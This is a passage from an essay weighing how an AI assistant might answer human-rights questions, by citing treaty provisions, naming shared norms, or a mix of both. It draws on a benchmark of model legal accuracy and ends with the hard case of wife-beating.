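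Citing single provisions, with their dates and the number of states that agreed to them, is the most accurate way to answer the questions about speech, holidays and the environment. It tells users what states have agreed to and lets them decide how much weight to give it. The company would have to keep the information up to date, and the assistant would have to get the law right. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested how well models apply the law in invented cases about the right to water. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 chose the applicable rule from a list of options 72 to 77 per cent of the time, with overall accuracy between 51 and 58 per cent.

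The pilot was small, and newer models that can look up a treaty should do better at naming the rule. Their answers on remedies may be harder to improve. Thais and colleagues had two people rate how well 40 answers covered a reference list of remedies, and their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed little more often than expected by chance. Citing a treaty and its date is also a poor reply to someone who asks whether slavery is wrong. Slavery's wrongness doesn't depend on how many states ban it, and an assistant that answered only with treaty articles would seem to be avoiding the question.

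The fourth option, naming shared norms without mentioning rights, is close to what Anthropic did in its 2026 constitution. It doesn't depend on the history of the movement or the health of the UN, and it can cover more than rights do. But Mittelstadt's warning applies to it most of all, and users who think the assistant has treated them unfairly would have no article to cite. It also puts unpopular minorities at risk if the company uses majority opinion to decide which norms are shared. The surveys in *Position* suggest that gay people in many countries would fare badly under such a rule.

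A combination seems better than any of the four alone. The company could list a few acts that the assistant should plainly call wrong, with reasons for each, so that the verdict doesn't rest on UN votes. For other questions about rights, the assistant could name the provision, its date and its legal force, then describe the moral disagreement. This would handle all four sample questions reasonably well.

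Wife-beating would be a harder case. The reasons against it are about as strong as those against slavery, but the survey from Tajikistan shows much less agreement. The company should probably still put wife-beating on the list, but if it does, it has to admit that it is taking a side.
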